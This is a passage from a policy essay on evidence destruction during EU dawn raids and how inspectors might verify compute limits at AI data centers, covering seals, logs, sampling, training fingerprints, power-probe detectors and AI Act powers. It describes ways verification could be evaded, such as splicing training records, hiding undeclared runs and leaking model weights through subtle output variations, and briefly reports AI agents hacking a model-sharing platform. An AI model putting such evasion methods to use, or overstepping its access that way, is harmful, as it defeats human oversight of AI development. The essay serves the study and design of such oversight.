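The weakest assumption is that inspectors notice every deletion. If they notice only one in four, the threshold falls from 10 points to 2.5 at the maximum obstruction fine and from 1.4 points to 0.35 at E.ON's rate.

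Thorough deletion is probably also harder to detect. IFF's employee left traces on his phone and a usable backup, but someone who thoroughly wiped the phone and the backup might avoid both fines. The companies most likely to be fined for obstruction would then be those that gained least from it, which weakens the deterrent.

Claims for damages make destroying evidence more attractive. Customers can sue cartel members for what they overpaid, and they do not have to prove the cartel if the Commission has already done so. If the company in the example expected to pay €500 million in damages on top of the €1 billion fine, its threshold would fall from 10 points to 6.7. At E.ON's rate, the threshold would be 0.9.

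The leniency programme gives companies a reason to preserve evidence, because handing it over can reduce their fines. Fuji began giving the Commission information in June 2002, within weeks of the videotape inspections, and eventually received a 40% reduction in its fine. Sony contributed little beyond not denying most of the facts, and got no reduction. If Sony had earned the same 40% and had not obstructed the inspection, it would have paid about €21.8 million instead of €47.2 million. The missed leniency reduction accounts for more of this difference than the obstruction penalty does.

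Sony might not have earned a 40% reduction, since the largest reductions go to the first company to provide useful evidence. But a cartel member that destroys its own copies also risks a partner handing over other copies. In the bitumen cartel, BP reported the others and paid no fine. Destroying evidence does not always rule out leniency later, though, as IFF's case showed.

### The employee's own motives

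The calculation so far treats the company as one person, but the employee who deleted IFF's messages did not have to pay any of the fine. If he was afraid of losing his job or of what colleagues would think of the messages, a larger fine for IFF would have made little difference to him.

A fine on the company can influence such an employee only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to train staff, warn them and collect their phones quickly. The strength of that incentive depends partly on whether those efforts lower the fine. A Finnish court decided in March 2025 that they should. An employee of the care company Attendo had deleted work-related WhatsApp messages during an inspection, although the legal director had specifically told the employee not to. Attendo had held seminars on inspections beforehand. It discovered the deletion itself, restored the messages and gave the authority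 a copy.

The Finnish authority asked for €4.4 million, but the court imposed €1.5 million. It took Attendo's cooperation and compliance efforts into account, and considered the manager's conduct neither foreseeable nor preventable, according to Bird & Bird's *Deleting work-related WhatsApp messages during inspection*. This seems a better approach than the Commission's in IFF's case, at least judging by the published summary, because it rewards a company for the precautions the fine is supposed to encourage. However, a company might hold a seminar mainly to get a lower fine.

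Some authorities punish individuals directly. Greece fined the chief executive of Motor Oil Hellas €50,000. In Hong Kong, an employee of a cleaning company went to prison for two months in 2025 for destroying and hiding documents during an inspection, the first such conviction there. In the United States, a military contractor pleaded guilty to destroying evidence after deleting text messages that his employer had told him to keep. The Commission has no such powers, but it may not need them at a company like Beryko, where the owners who direct the obstruction also ultimately bear the company's fine.

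### Whether anyone can measure deterrence

No published study appears to have measured whether the Commission's fines deter obstruction. The Commission has imposed four such fines since 2008, which could mean that companies seldom obstruct inspections or that inspectors seldom notice when they do. Plesner reports an "uptick" in fines across the EU, but that could reflect more obstruction, better forensic tools or stricter authorities.

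There have been more known incidents of obstruction than fines. Jones Day reports that in June 2008 the Commission opened proceedings against a French pharmaceutical company that had refused to let inspectors examine and copy certain documents without a national search warrant. The Commission does not appear to have fined the company. It also did not separately fine Nexans over the wiped hard drive.

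The legal scholar Chris William Sanchirico gave a theoretical reason to doubt that larger fines would help much. He argued in *Detection Avoidance* (2006) that penalties for destroying evidence encourage offenders to destroy less but also to hide the destruction better. He expected more from designing investigations to make tampering difficult. On this view, the Commission would gain more by copying phones sooner than by raising the fine for wiping them.

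Nobody can count undetected obstruction, but the Commission could estimate part of it by inspecting several cartel members on the same day and comparing the chats on their phones. It would find messages that only one side had deleted, and could check how many of those deletions its forensic tools had already detected. It would still miss cases like the one in Poland, where employees at both companies deleted the conversation.

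## Using seals, account blocks and copying at an AI data center

An AI data center is a building full of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train AI models and to run trained models for users (inference). The Commission developed its raids for offices, where the evidence is in emails, chats and notebooks. At a data center, inspectors would mainly look for traces of computation.

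Suppose a law or treaty limits how much computing power a company may use to train a model, or requires safety tests before release. Inspectors would need to find out which computations ran, on how many chips, and whether they broke the rule. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this into two tasks: checking the work a company has declared, and making sure there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centers. A raid could help with both tasks at a known data center, but it won't find a hidden one.

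Undeclared work is harder to deal with because inspectors have to establish that something did not happen. Although a single chat can prove a cartel, inspectors would need more than one file to prove that 100,000 chips did only what the company says they did during the spring.

The evidence is in four places:

- chip memory, which holds the model and data that the chips are working on at that moment;
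- storage, which holds saved model checkpoints, code and training data;
- job and network logs, which record who started a computation, how many chips it used, how long it ran and how much data it moved;
- power records, which show how hard the chips were working and when.

The company's administrators can usually change everything in the first three places. Power records are harder to falsify if the electricity supplier keeps its own, but a monthly total reveals little about what the chips were computing.

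### A sealed door and an open network

The seal on E.ON's door showed that someone had lifted it. A seal on a server hall would detect entry just as well, but engineers can usually control the machines remotely. Someone in another city could delete a model checkpoint in seconds without breaking the seal.

A seal would also hinder repairs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) estimates one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours, based on figures from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. With 100,000 chips, that is 48 failures a day, or 144 over the 72 hours for which EU inspectors should normally leave a seal in place. Not every failure requires a technician to visit the rack, but the inspectors would have to either keep opening and resealing the hall or accept a growing number of idle machines.

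Seals make more sense for things that people can change only by hand. Inspectors could seal a cabinet of drives they have removed, a rack of chips that the company has switched off, or unused network sockets. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests using cameras for a similar purpose, to confirm that nobody removes, adds or modifies chips. It considers joint monitoring of everything that enters and leaves a data center feasible in less than two years, probably using the fences and cameras that such sites already have.

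### Accounts that belong to software

In Prague, inspectors had only four email accounts to block, and one block failed because an administrator's colleague reset a password. A data center has many more kinds of account. Software uses its own accounts to start jobs, move files and delete old ones, and these accounts keep working when no employees are there. Equipment suppliers, cloud customers and engineers at other offices may also have remote access. Many of them log in with digital keys, which can stay valid after a password change.

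Blocking an engineer's account doesn't necessarily stop a job the engineer has already started. A job set to delete files at midnight will probably still delete them. But if inspectors also block the automated accounts, they may crash a training run that has nothing to do with the case, or stop backups they might need later.

It seems better for the company to leave the accounts working and withdraw only their permission to delete or overwrite the relevant files. Many storage systems can make files undeletable for a fixed period. The inspectors would still depend on the company's administrators to apply the restriction, as they did in EPH's case, and would need to find out who could undo it.

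### Cutting the connection

Under the European Commission's explanatory note, a company may have to temporarily disconnect running computers from the network. If inspectors cut every outside link to a data center, they would lock out all remote administrators at once, without having to identify them first. But automated jobs inside the building would keep running, including any that delete files.

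Disconnection would also cut off everyone else who uses the data center, including chatbot users and cloud customers who are paying for machines there. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Baker and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100, 100,000 idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, more than the €2.5 million EPH paid for its obstruction.

Inspectors could reduce this damage by isolating only the suspect's servers, but they would need an accurate plan of the network, which they would usually have to get from the company. Isolating servers this way also works badly if several customers share the same machines or storage.

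A suspect may also be using more than one building. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes the deliberately pessimistic assumption that companies will be able to train large models across several data centers with little loss of efficiency. If so, cutting off one building would leave copies of the model in the others, under the control of people who now know about the raid. Inspectors would have to arrive at all the buildings at the same time, as the Commission tries to do with the members of a cartel.

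### Logs that expire and memory that empties

At a data center, a litigation hold would have to stop scheduled deletion by software, more than deletion by people. Logs often expire after days or weeks, and a training run may keep only its latest few checkpoints to save space. Inspectors would have to ask which systems delete data automatically and have the company suspend deletion on each one. If they missed the job scheduler, they could lose the best record of which customer used which chips.

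The cost of keeping checkpoints seems manageable. If a training run saves a 2-terabyte checkpoint every hour, a 30-day hold adds about 1,400 terabytes. At the price Cankaya and colleagues use, €500 for a 28-terabyte hard drive, the drives alone would cost about €26,000.

Users' conversations with a model are more sensitive. Baker and colleagues note that some AI companies let customers choose "zero data retention", and keeping all prompts would break that promise. They suggest keeping only a random sample. The company would give inspectors a hash of each conversation, the inspectors would choose some of the hashes without seeing the text, and the company would store only the matching conversations.

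A hold cannot preserve chip memory in the same way, because the memory loses its contents without power. If inspectors switch a server off or pull out its chips, they lose the model and data it was processing. They can safely remove an idle storage drive, but if it is encrypted they also need the key, which may have been in the memory of the server they just switched off.

The contents of memory can disappear even with the power on. Nvidia's chips have a confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the company that runs the server. In this mode, the chip overwrites memory with zeros when software releases it, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of the chips. Evidence could therefore be lost when a job ends.

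The memory could be very informative while the job runs. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, sit there unencrypted because decrypting them for every use would be too slow. Access controls restrict who can read them. In confidential-computing mode, these controls exclude even the cloud company, so inspectors who raid it might need its customer's help.

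It would therefore make sense to have running jobs save checkpoints first, then suspend automatic deletion, and only then disconnect or switch off anything. But saving checkpoints gives the company's own software a few minutes in which it could save something other than what was in memory.

### How long it would take to copy everything

To estimate whether inspectors could copy everything at a data center, as they copy whole drives in an office, we assume they have one network link of 100 gigabits per second, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as typical at the edge of a data center. We also assume that the link runs at full speed day and night, with no slowdown from encryption or other causes, and that the storage at both ends can keep up.

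There are eight bits in a byte, so the link carries 12.5 gigabytes per second, and:

copying time = amount of data ÷ 12.5 gigabytes per second

The example has 100,000 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and 100 petabytes of storage. The servers also have ordinary memory, up to 3 terabytes for an eight-GPU server in a Cisco reference design. 100,000 chips would need 12,500 such servers.

| Data to copy | Size | One link | Ten links |
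|---|---|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 2 terabytes | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 16 seconds |
| Memory of all the chips | 19.2 petabytes | 18 days | 1.8 days |
| Ordinary memory of all the servers | 37.5 petabytes | 35 days | 3.5 days |
| All storage | 100 petabytes | 93 days | 9.3 days |

In four days and nights, about the length of an ordinary inspection, one link could carry 4.3 petabytes, enough for 2,160 checkpoints or about 4% of the storage. Ten links would make a full copy of the storage conceivable, but the inspectors would need about 3,600 hard drives to hold it, and as many again for a second copy. The drives for one copy would be too bulky for a sealed envelope, though they would cost only about €1.8 million.

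Another problem is that the memory keeps changing during copying. If copying takes 18 days, the copy combines the first chip's memory from day 1 with the last chip's memory from day 18, so it doesn't show the state of the data center at any one time. To get a consistent copy, the company would have to pause every chip.

It could instead save the memory locally. Cisco's server has 30 terabytes of storage, and eight chips with 192 gigabytes each hold about 1.5 terabytes. If the drives in each server could write a combined 10 gigabytes per second, all 12,500 servers could save their chips' memory at the same time in under three minutes. The inspectors could then take only the parts they wanted. This would work only if the drives had enough free space and the company's software saved the memory completely and without alteration.

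A complete copy would also be of limited use. The Commission's software indexes words, so it could search logs, code and engineers' messages, but a model checkpoint is mostly numbers. To learn what a model can do, the inspectors would have to run it, and for a large model they would need their own AI chips. They would also be holding what may be the company's most valuable secret.

Inspectors would have to either select checkpoints or sample them at random. To select them, inspectors would first read the messages and job logs, as in an ordinary raid, and use them to decide which checkpoints to copy. This suits a case with a specific suspicion. A random sample is more useful if the question is whether the company's records as a whole are accurate.

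### What a random sample can detect

If a share *p* of the records is false and inspectors check *k* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of detecting false entries that make up 0.1% of the records. If 1% are false, 300 checks give a 95% chance. The total number of records hardly affects these chances, so inspectors don't need a larger sample for a larger data center.

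Random sampling is good at finding widespread violations but bad at finding isolated ones. If one record among a million were false, 3,200 checks would have about a 0.3% chance of finding it. Inspectors looking for one incriminating chat should not rely on random sampling. But training a very large model takes thousands of chips and often months, so a hidden training run would be hard to confine to a few records.

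The sample must also come from a complete list that the company cannot edit after learning what the inspectors want to see. An ordinary raid provides no such list. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 is about how to create one before a raid.

### Fingerprints recorded before the raid

Hash values taken during a raid cannot reveal earlier deletions. If a company deposits hash values with an outside body as it works, inspectors arrive with a list of what should exist and can tell if a checkpoint is missing.

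*SciCheck* (2026) applies this idea to scientists who want to prove that they trained a model as they reported. The scientist divides the training run into short segments, hashes the checkpoints, and uses a Merkle tree to combine the hashes into one, against which anyone can later check a single checkpoint. The scientist records the combined hash publicly. A random number generated afterwards determines which segments the verifier will check. The scientist keeps those segments and deletes the rest, which also solves most of the storage problem.

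*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents a system that records a fingerprint of the model at every training step. Each entry depends on the one before, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the entries after it. The system also replays occasional steps to check that they produce the recorded results. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a run with a 2-billion-parameter model, it made training at most 19% slower and used at most 11% more memory.

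The system works, but it has been tested only at a small scale. A 2-terabyte checkpoint could hold a trillion parameters at two bytes each, 500 times as many as in the largest test. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot forge or extract the disguised program that runs on the trainer's own machine and signs the entries. This may be reasonable for their public leaderboard of research results, but a company facing a fine of 1% of its turnover would have more reason and more money to attack the program.

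Fingerprints also cover only the work that a company records. A company could keep a perfect chain for one training run and start a second run that it never mentions.

### Re-running part of the work

A fingerprint proves that a file has not changed since the company recorded the fingerprint, but not that the file was genuine. To test whether training checkpoints are genuine, inspectors can repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the result matches the second. For inference, they can give the model a recorded prompt and compare its answer with the recorded one.

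Honest runs of the same computation do not always match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which checks single blocks of a computation inside a protected part of a processor, therefore accepts small numerical differences. A cheat can escape detection by keeping any changes within that tolerance. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) removes the differences for inference by using whole numbers, so that every machine produces identical bits. It does not develop a full verification protocol, and notes that repeating everything would take as much computation as the original work.

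A company could also try to fake a run that passes the test. Baker and colleagues describe "glue-ing", in which someone joins records of two different training runs and presents them as one. Only the join is false, so a random sample would probably miss it. A company could also use "training" code that overwrites the model with prepared numbers instead of computing them. Researchers have proposed checks that need little computation and can be run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the model's parameters, but have tested them only to a limited extent.

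The two sides also have to agree on where to repeat the work. The company won't want its model on the inspectors' computers, and the inspectors have no reason to trust the company's computers. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster", where the inspectors supply and run the machines while the company guards the outer room and controls what information leaves. This arrangement resembles a continued inspection in Brussels, with the company's lawyers watching. Harack and colleagues also want a data center that both sides have verified. Neither facility appears to exist yet.

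Policy proposals also include re-running declared work less often than they include inspectors. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits requested by a state that suspects a violation. Three include re-running.

### A power probe tested on one chip

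A sensor on the power cable is the nearest thing to a seal on the computation itself. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of training, inference and idling. A program fitted only to readings from inference and idling raised an alarm at anything else, so it needed no prior examples of training.

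Kimpson then tried to disguise the training in five ways, such as alternating it with inference or running both at once. The program flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained training. On the test day, it also detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of inference, with a typical delay of three seconds.

Earlier attempts used examples to teach programs to recognise AI training. According to Kimpson, two experiments in 2026 reached 97% and 98% accuracy, but detection fell to 43% and 48% for some disguises the programs had not encountered. One team raised detection back to at least 98% by adding a test. Teaching a program what the permitted work looks like seems better, since inspectors can't foresee every disguise.

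Like a seal that fails to show "VOID", the probe can fail without anyone noticing. The program depends on recordings of the permitted work, which the inspectors make while the operator runs the chip. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set the alarm threshold, the program no longer detected training that ran alongside inference. It still recognised training that ran alone, so inspectors who tested it with an obvious example could wrongly conclude that it worked.

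The program was also tested on only one chip, where it raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data center with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has tested this. Kimpson also used a small model, with 168 million parameters, and did not let an opponent adapt its evasion methods to the detector.

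### Network taps and enclosures still on the drawing board

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that would hash all data entering and leaving a data center. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the company would keep the data. If the inspectors challenged a hash, the company would have to produce the matching data and repeat the work behind it. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any electronics, would let the company check that only hashes reach the inspectors, and neither side would have to trust the other's processors.

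For a data center with 100,000 GPUs, one estimate is at most 200 petabytes of hashes and 1,260 petabytes of original data a year. The drives for the original data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data center's cost. More efficient storage could reduce the volume by several orders of magnitude.

The device would make it difficult to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it would not prevent the work itself. A company could still smuggle out information by hiding it in slight variations in a model's answers. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to transfer a 1-terabyte model in under three days. Inference that produces identical bits every time would largely prevent such leaks.

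The device is only a design so far. A software simulation of it handled about 39 megabits per second, while a single data center link carries 100 gigabits per second. Other teams have built hardware that performs some of the functions at full speed, so the gap may be easier to close than it looks.

Taps between the servers inside the building would reveal more about hidden work, but Baker and colleagues estimate that each tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would again have to sample. Baker and colleagues also call it an "unsolved problem" to confirm from this traffic that the chips ran only the declared program.

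Inspectors might not need to copy chip memory if they could check that it contains what the company says. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a scheme in which a chip stores a known block of data in its fast memory. The chip must respond to queries about the block at random times, and it can respond quickly enough only if the block is still in that memory. Baker and colleagues suggest filling most of the memory with known data, which would leave little room for a hidden model.

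All these measures depend on nobody tampering with the equipment. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes an enclosure for AI chips, with seals, locks and cameras to show whether someone had opened it. It estimates that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years, and that companies could fit the enclosures to existing data centers within one to three years. The enclosure would serve roughly the same purpose as the seal in the E.ON case, but companies would fit it before any suspicion arose, and a camera would monitor it.

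A few organisations have started to build parts of such a system. The engineering firm Amodo, which hosted the chip for Kimpson's experiment, is building a pilot with network taps and re-running on a rack of H200 chips, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing is setting up a test site at a government-funded European research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance, according to Lucid's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. This is a better test than most products get before an inspector relies on them. Lucid's second site, in California, had one cabinet and no guaranteed GPUs when Lucid's *ai infra field guide* described it.

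Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on computation in data centers, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. Experiments since then support some optimism about the individual parts of a verification system, but none has shown that the parts work together in a large data center against a company that is trying to cheat.

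### Switching off what inspectors cannot check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require owners to switch off chips whose use inspectors cannot verify. Inspectors or approved devices would have to keep confirming that the chips stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as a reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point.

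A seal would be much more useful once the racks are powered down than on a running server hall, since nobody could then change their contents over the network. But the shutdown erases the chips' memory, so inspectors who want its contents as evidence have to save them first. A shutdown also costs as much as disconnecting all the customers, or about $430 million if 100,000 chips stand idle for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour. Baker and colleagues would reserve such a pause for extreme cases.

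## Who could order an AI data center inspection and punish obstruction

Someone needs the legal power to send inspectors to an AI data center, however good its seals and sensors are. In the EU, this would most likely be the Commission, which enforces the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, against developers of general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can do many different tasks. No authority has the power to order such inspections between states.

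### What the Commission can demand from a model's developer

Article 91 of the AI Act covers requests for information, Article 92 covers evaluations of models, and Article 101 covers fines.

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a developer for the technical documentation it must keep and any other information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, can evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. In both cases it must first consult a board of member state representatives. Its request for access must state the reasons and a deadline, so the developer learns what the Commission is looking for before giving access.

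Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to comply with the rules or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, "access" may include the source code, the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for as much access as the developer's own employees have.

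Access to the hosting infrastructure probably does not include a visit to a data center. Article 92 refers to access to the model through "technical means and tools", and an implementing regulation cannot add powers to the law it implements. Under these rules, an official could log in to the servers but could not enter the building unannounced, seal a rack or make a forensic copy of the storage. The company may also be training its next model on different servers from those that host the finished one.

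The Commission can require the developer to switch off any logs that would record the Commission's access, if necessary to protect the evaluation. This makes sense, because a developer that saw the test questions could adjust the model to them. But logs are useful evidence, as the EPH case showed, and without them a dispute about what the evaluators did would be harder to settle.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It applies to intentional or negligent breaches of the substantive rules, and to refusing access or giving misleading information. In competition law, the ceiling for obstruction is a tenth of that for a cartel. Here the ceilings are equal, so a developer that expected the maximum fine for refusing access could not save on fines by hiding a violation. It might still refuse if the evidence could get its model banned, since losing the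 European market could cost much more than 3% of one year's turnover.

Daily penalties would help against a developer that keeps refusing, but the AI Act is unclear on whether they are allowed. Article 101 mentions "periodic penalty payments" in its rules for setting amounts, but it grants only the power to impose fines.

The Commission has a stronger tool for urgent cases in interim measures, which it can order before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and it finds an infringement at first sight. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission has no comparable power to stop a company from selling its products because someone broke a seal during a raid.

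### What the Commission has done with these powers

The powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

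The requests came a few weeks after several AI companies disclosed security incidents. In one, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases", according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the affair as the AI Act's first test. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

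In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December it was still assessing the replies, and formal proceedings could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission does not appear to have used its power to demand access to a model, ordered interim measures or fined anyone under these rules.

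So far, the Commission has relied on what the companies tell it. The signatories of an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises, object that the most demanding obligations rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about evaluation results and the amount of computing power used. Officials with access to a model could repeat the tests to help check evaluation results. Access would help much less with computing power, because officials can't reliably tell from a finished model how many chips trained it or for how long. To check computing power, they would need the job logs and power records at the data center.

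### Inspections of AI systems

The AI Act contains a power to raid companies, but for a different purpose. The law distinguishes AI models from AI systems, which are products built on models, such as chatbots. In July 2026 the EU amended the rules on systems through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The AI Office is now solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. Its new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

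Article 75a lets the AI Office's inspectors enter business premises, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms or records. The rules on police help and on the national judge's limited role are almost the same as in a competition case. The article is evidently based on Regulation 1/2003 or a later law derived from it.

The AI Office also has two powers that the Commission is still considering for competition cases. It can inspect remotely, and it can order a company to retain "all data and documents" the Office considers necessary. This wording would cover a model checkpoint, which X could argue is not a "document" under the Grok order. If the AI Office finds a violation, it can also charge the company for the full cost of enforcement. In the Red Bull competition case, the Commission paid the company's hotel bills in Brussels.

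| | Competition inspection | AI Act, general-purpose models | AI Act, systems under the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced entry | Yes | No | Yes, at the company's premises in the EU |
| Copying | Yes | No general power, but access to weights and source code | Yes |
| Sealing | Yes | No | Yes |
| Preservation order | No separate power | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine for obstruction | 1% of turnover | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Generally 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
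| Daily penalties | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Mentioned, but not clearly granted | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

An AI company could therefore face a raid over its chatbot but not over the model inside it. The two are hard to separate in practice because they run on the same servers and the same engineers write about both. Article 75a allows the AI Office to use what it collects only "for the purpose of this Regulation", which covers the whole AI Act, including its rules on models, so the AI Office might try to use documents from a chatbot raid in a case about the model. The EU courts confine competition inspectors to the subject of the inspection decision, and they would probably object if the chatbot was only a pretext.

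Rented data centers are another gap, because inspectors may enter only the premises "of the operator concerned". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* gives the law's definition of an operator, which covers developers, importers, distributors and professional users of AI systems, but not a cloud company that only rents out chips. General EU product law is wider, since the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) lets authorities enter premises that a company "uses" for its business. But the preamble to the Digital Omnibus says that the AI Office may not use a general power to get around the limits of a specific one. The AI Office could perhaps ask a national authority to inspect instead, because that authority would use its own powers under national law.

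For now, an inspection could mainly concern prohibited practices and transparency duties, because most rules for high-risk AI systems will apply only from December 2027 or August 2028. The AI Office does not appear to have carried out an inspection so far.

### What national authorities can add

Each member state has market surveillance authorities, which check that products on sale, such as toys and machinery, comply with EU law. Regulation 2019/1020 allows them to make unannounced on-site inspections, and the AI Act extends this power to AI systems. They remain responsible for the systems that the AI Office doesn't supervise, such as recruitment software that a small company has built on someone else's model.

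Officials could enter a data center during these inspections, but probably not to find out how a leading developer trains its models. Only the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and it has no power to enter premises to do so. If a developer secretly trained a model in Frankfurt without the required safety measures, nobody could make an unannounced visit under the Act to prove it.

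This gap seems to result from how the law developed rather than from a deliberate choice to protect developers. The EU wrote the model rules around documents and tests, then added inspection powers for systems two years later. It could close most of the gap by extending Article 75a to models. Inspectors still couldn't enter a data center in Texas, because they may enter only premises in the EU. Whether they could inspect data there remotely is the same question that came up with Nuctech's mailboxes.

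### What a raid takes for granted

Now suppose that several countries have agreed to limit how much computing power anyone may use to train a model, and one of them suspects another of cheating. The data center may belong to a company, but it may also belong to the army or to a state laboratory. EU inspections depend on at least five things that would then be missing or in doubt:

- **A standing authority.** The Commission has trained inspectors and forensic software, and can adopt an inspection decision within its own building. No international body can do this for AI. Finland and Norway lead an initiative for one that would monitor AI safety, and 20 other countries have signed it, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. The EU supports it, but the United States opposes international regulation.
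- **Courts.** E.ON spent more than four years contesting its fine and then had to accept the result. An international court can usually hear a case only if both states have agreed to its jurisdiction.
- **Police.** No police force will help inspectors force their way into another country's military data center.
- **Turnover.** A defence ministry has no sales from which to calculate a fine, and fining a state-owned company takes money from the government that may have ordered the violation.
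- **A state that does not shield the company.** Germany's competition authority helped to inspect E.ON. China, by contrast, prohibited anyone from assisting the Commission against Nuctech.

With enough money and time, a treaty could create the authority and the tribunal. The other conditions are harder to replace. In an ordinary raid, inspectors can rely on the state to back them with force, but under a treaty they would be investigating the state itself.

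### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The closest counterpart to a dawn raid between states is the challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member can request one at any site in another member's territory, and the inspected state may not refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. It must record vehicles leaving the site while the two sides settle the perimeter, and the inspectors then monitor the exits. The state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive before letting them inside. It may also remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers under the rules on "managed access", to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. No state is known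 to have requested such an inspection.

This timetable suits chemicals, which are hard to move unseen and tend to leave traces, but it would not suit an AI data center. Five days can pass between notice and entry, and in that time a single 100-gigabit link could carry away 5.4 petabytes, or 2,700 checkpoints of 2 terabytes each. Inspectors watching the gates for lorries would not see the transfer. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that the parties may want to monitor network traffic jointly so that nobody can move model weights out improperly, but does not go into detail. Logging off the computers could also hide most of what the inspectors came to see.

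One managed access rule is still worth keeping, though. It lets the inspected state ask inspectors to choose a limited number of buildings at random instead of seeing all of them. Inspectors at a data center could choose servers or segments of a training run the same way, which would expose fewer secrets and still make widespread cheating risky.

The possibility of a challenge inspection may have deterred some violations, even though no state has requested one in almost three decades. But a state that makes a request publicly accuses another government, may find nothing, and can expect a request in return. The Commission does not have these worries when it raids a cable maker. An AI agreement that depended on accusations between rivals might also struggle to get anyone to make the first one.

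### What could replace the fine

The mildest substitute is a formal finding that a state has broken the agreement. The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention went further in 2021 by suspending Syria's voting rights after investigators had blamed its air force for chemical attacks. Losing a vote matters little to a government that thinks it needs the forbidden weapon. A finding is more useful for helping other states justify stronger measures.

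An adverse inference rule lets inspectors assume the worst when someone has interfered with the evidence. EU law already comes close. E.ON had to show that a "VOID" marking on a seal did not mean the seal had been broken, and the Commission may decide a foreign subsidy case on the facts it has if a company withholds information. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, can report a state to the UN Security Council if it cannot verify that no nuclear material has gone missing, without having to prove where the material went.

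North Korea's case shows the limits of such an inference. In December 2002 the country removed the IAEA's seals at its Yongbyon nuclear site and disabled the cameras. The seals had worked as intended, and the breach was clear without expert evidence. The IAEA's board referred the matter to the Security Council within two months, but no one was able or willing to enforce compliance, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

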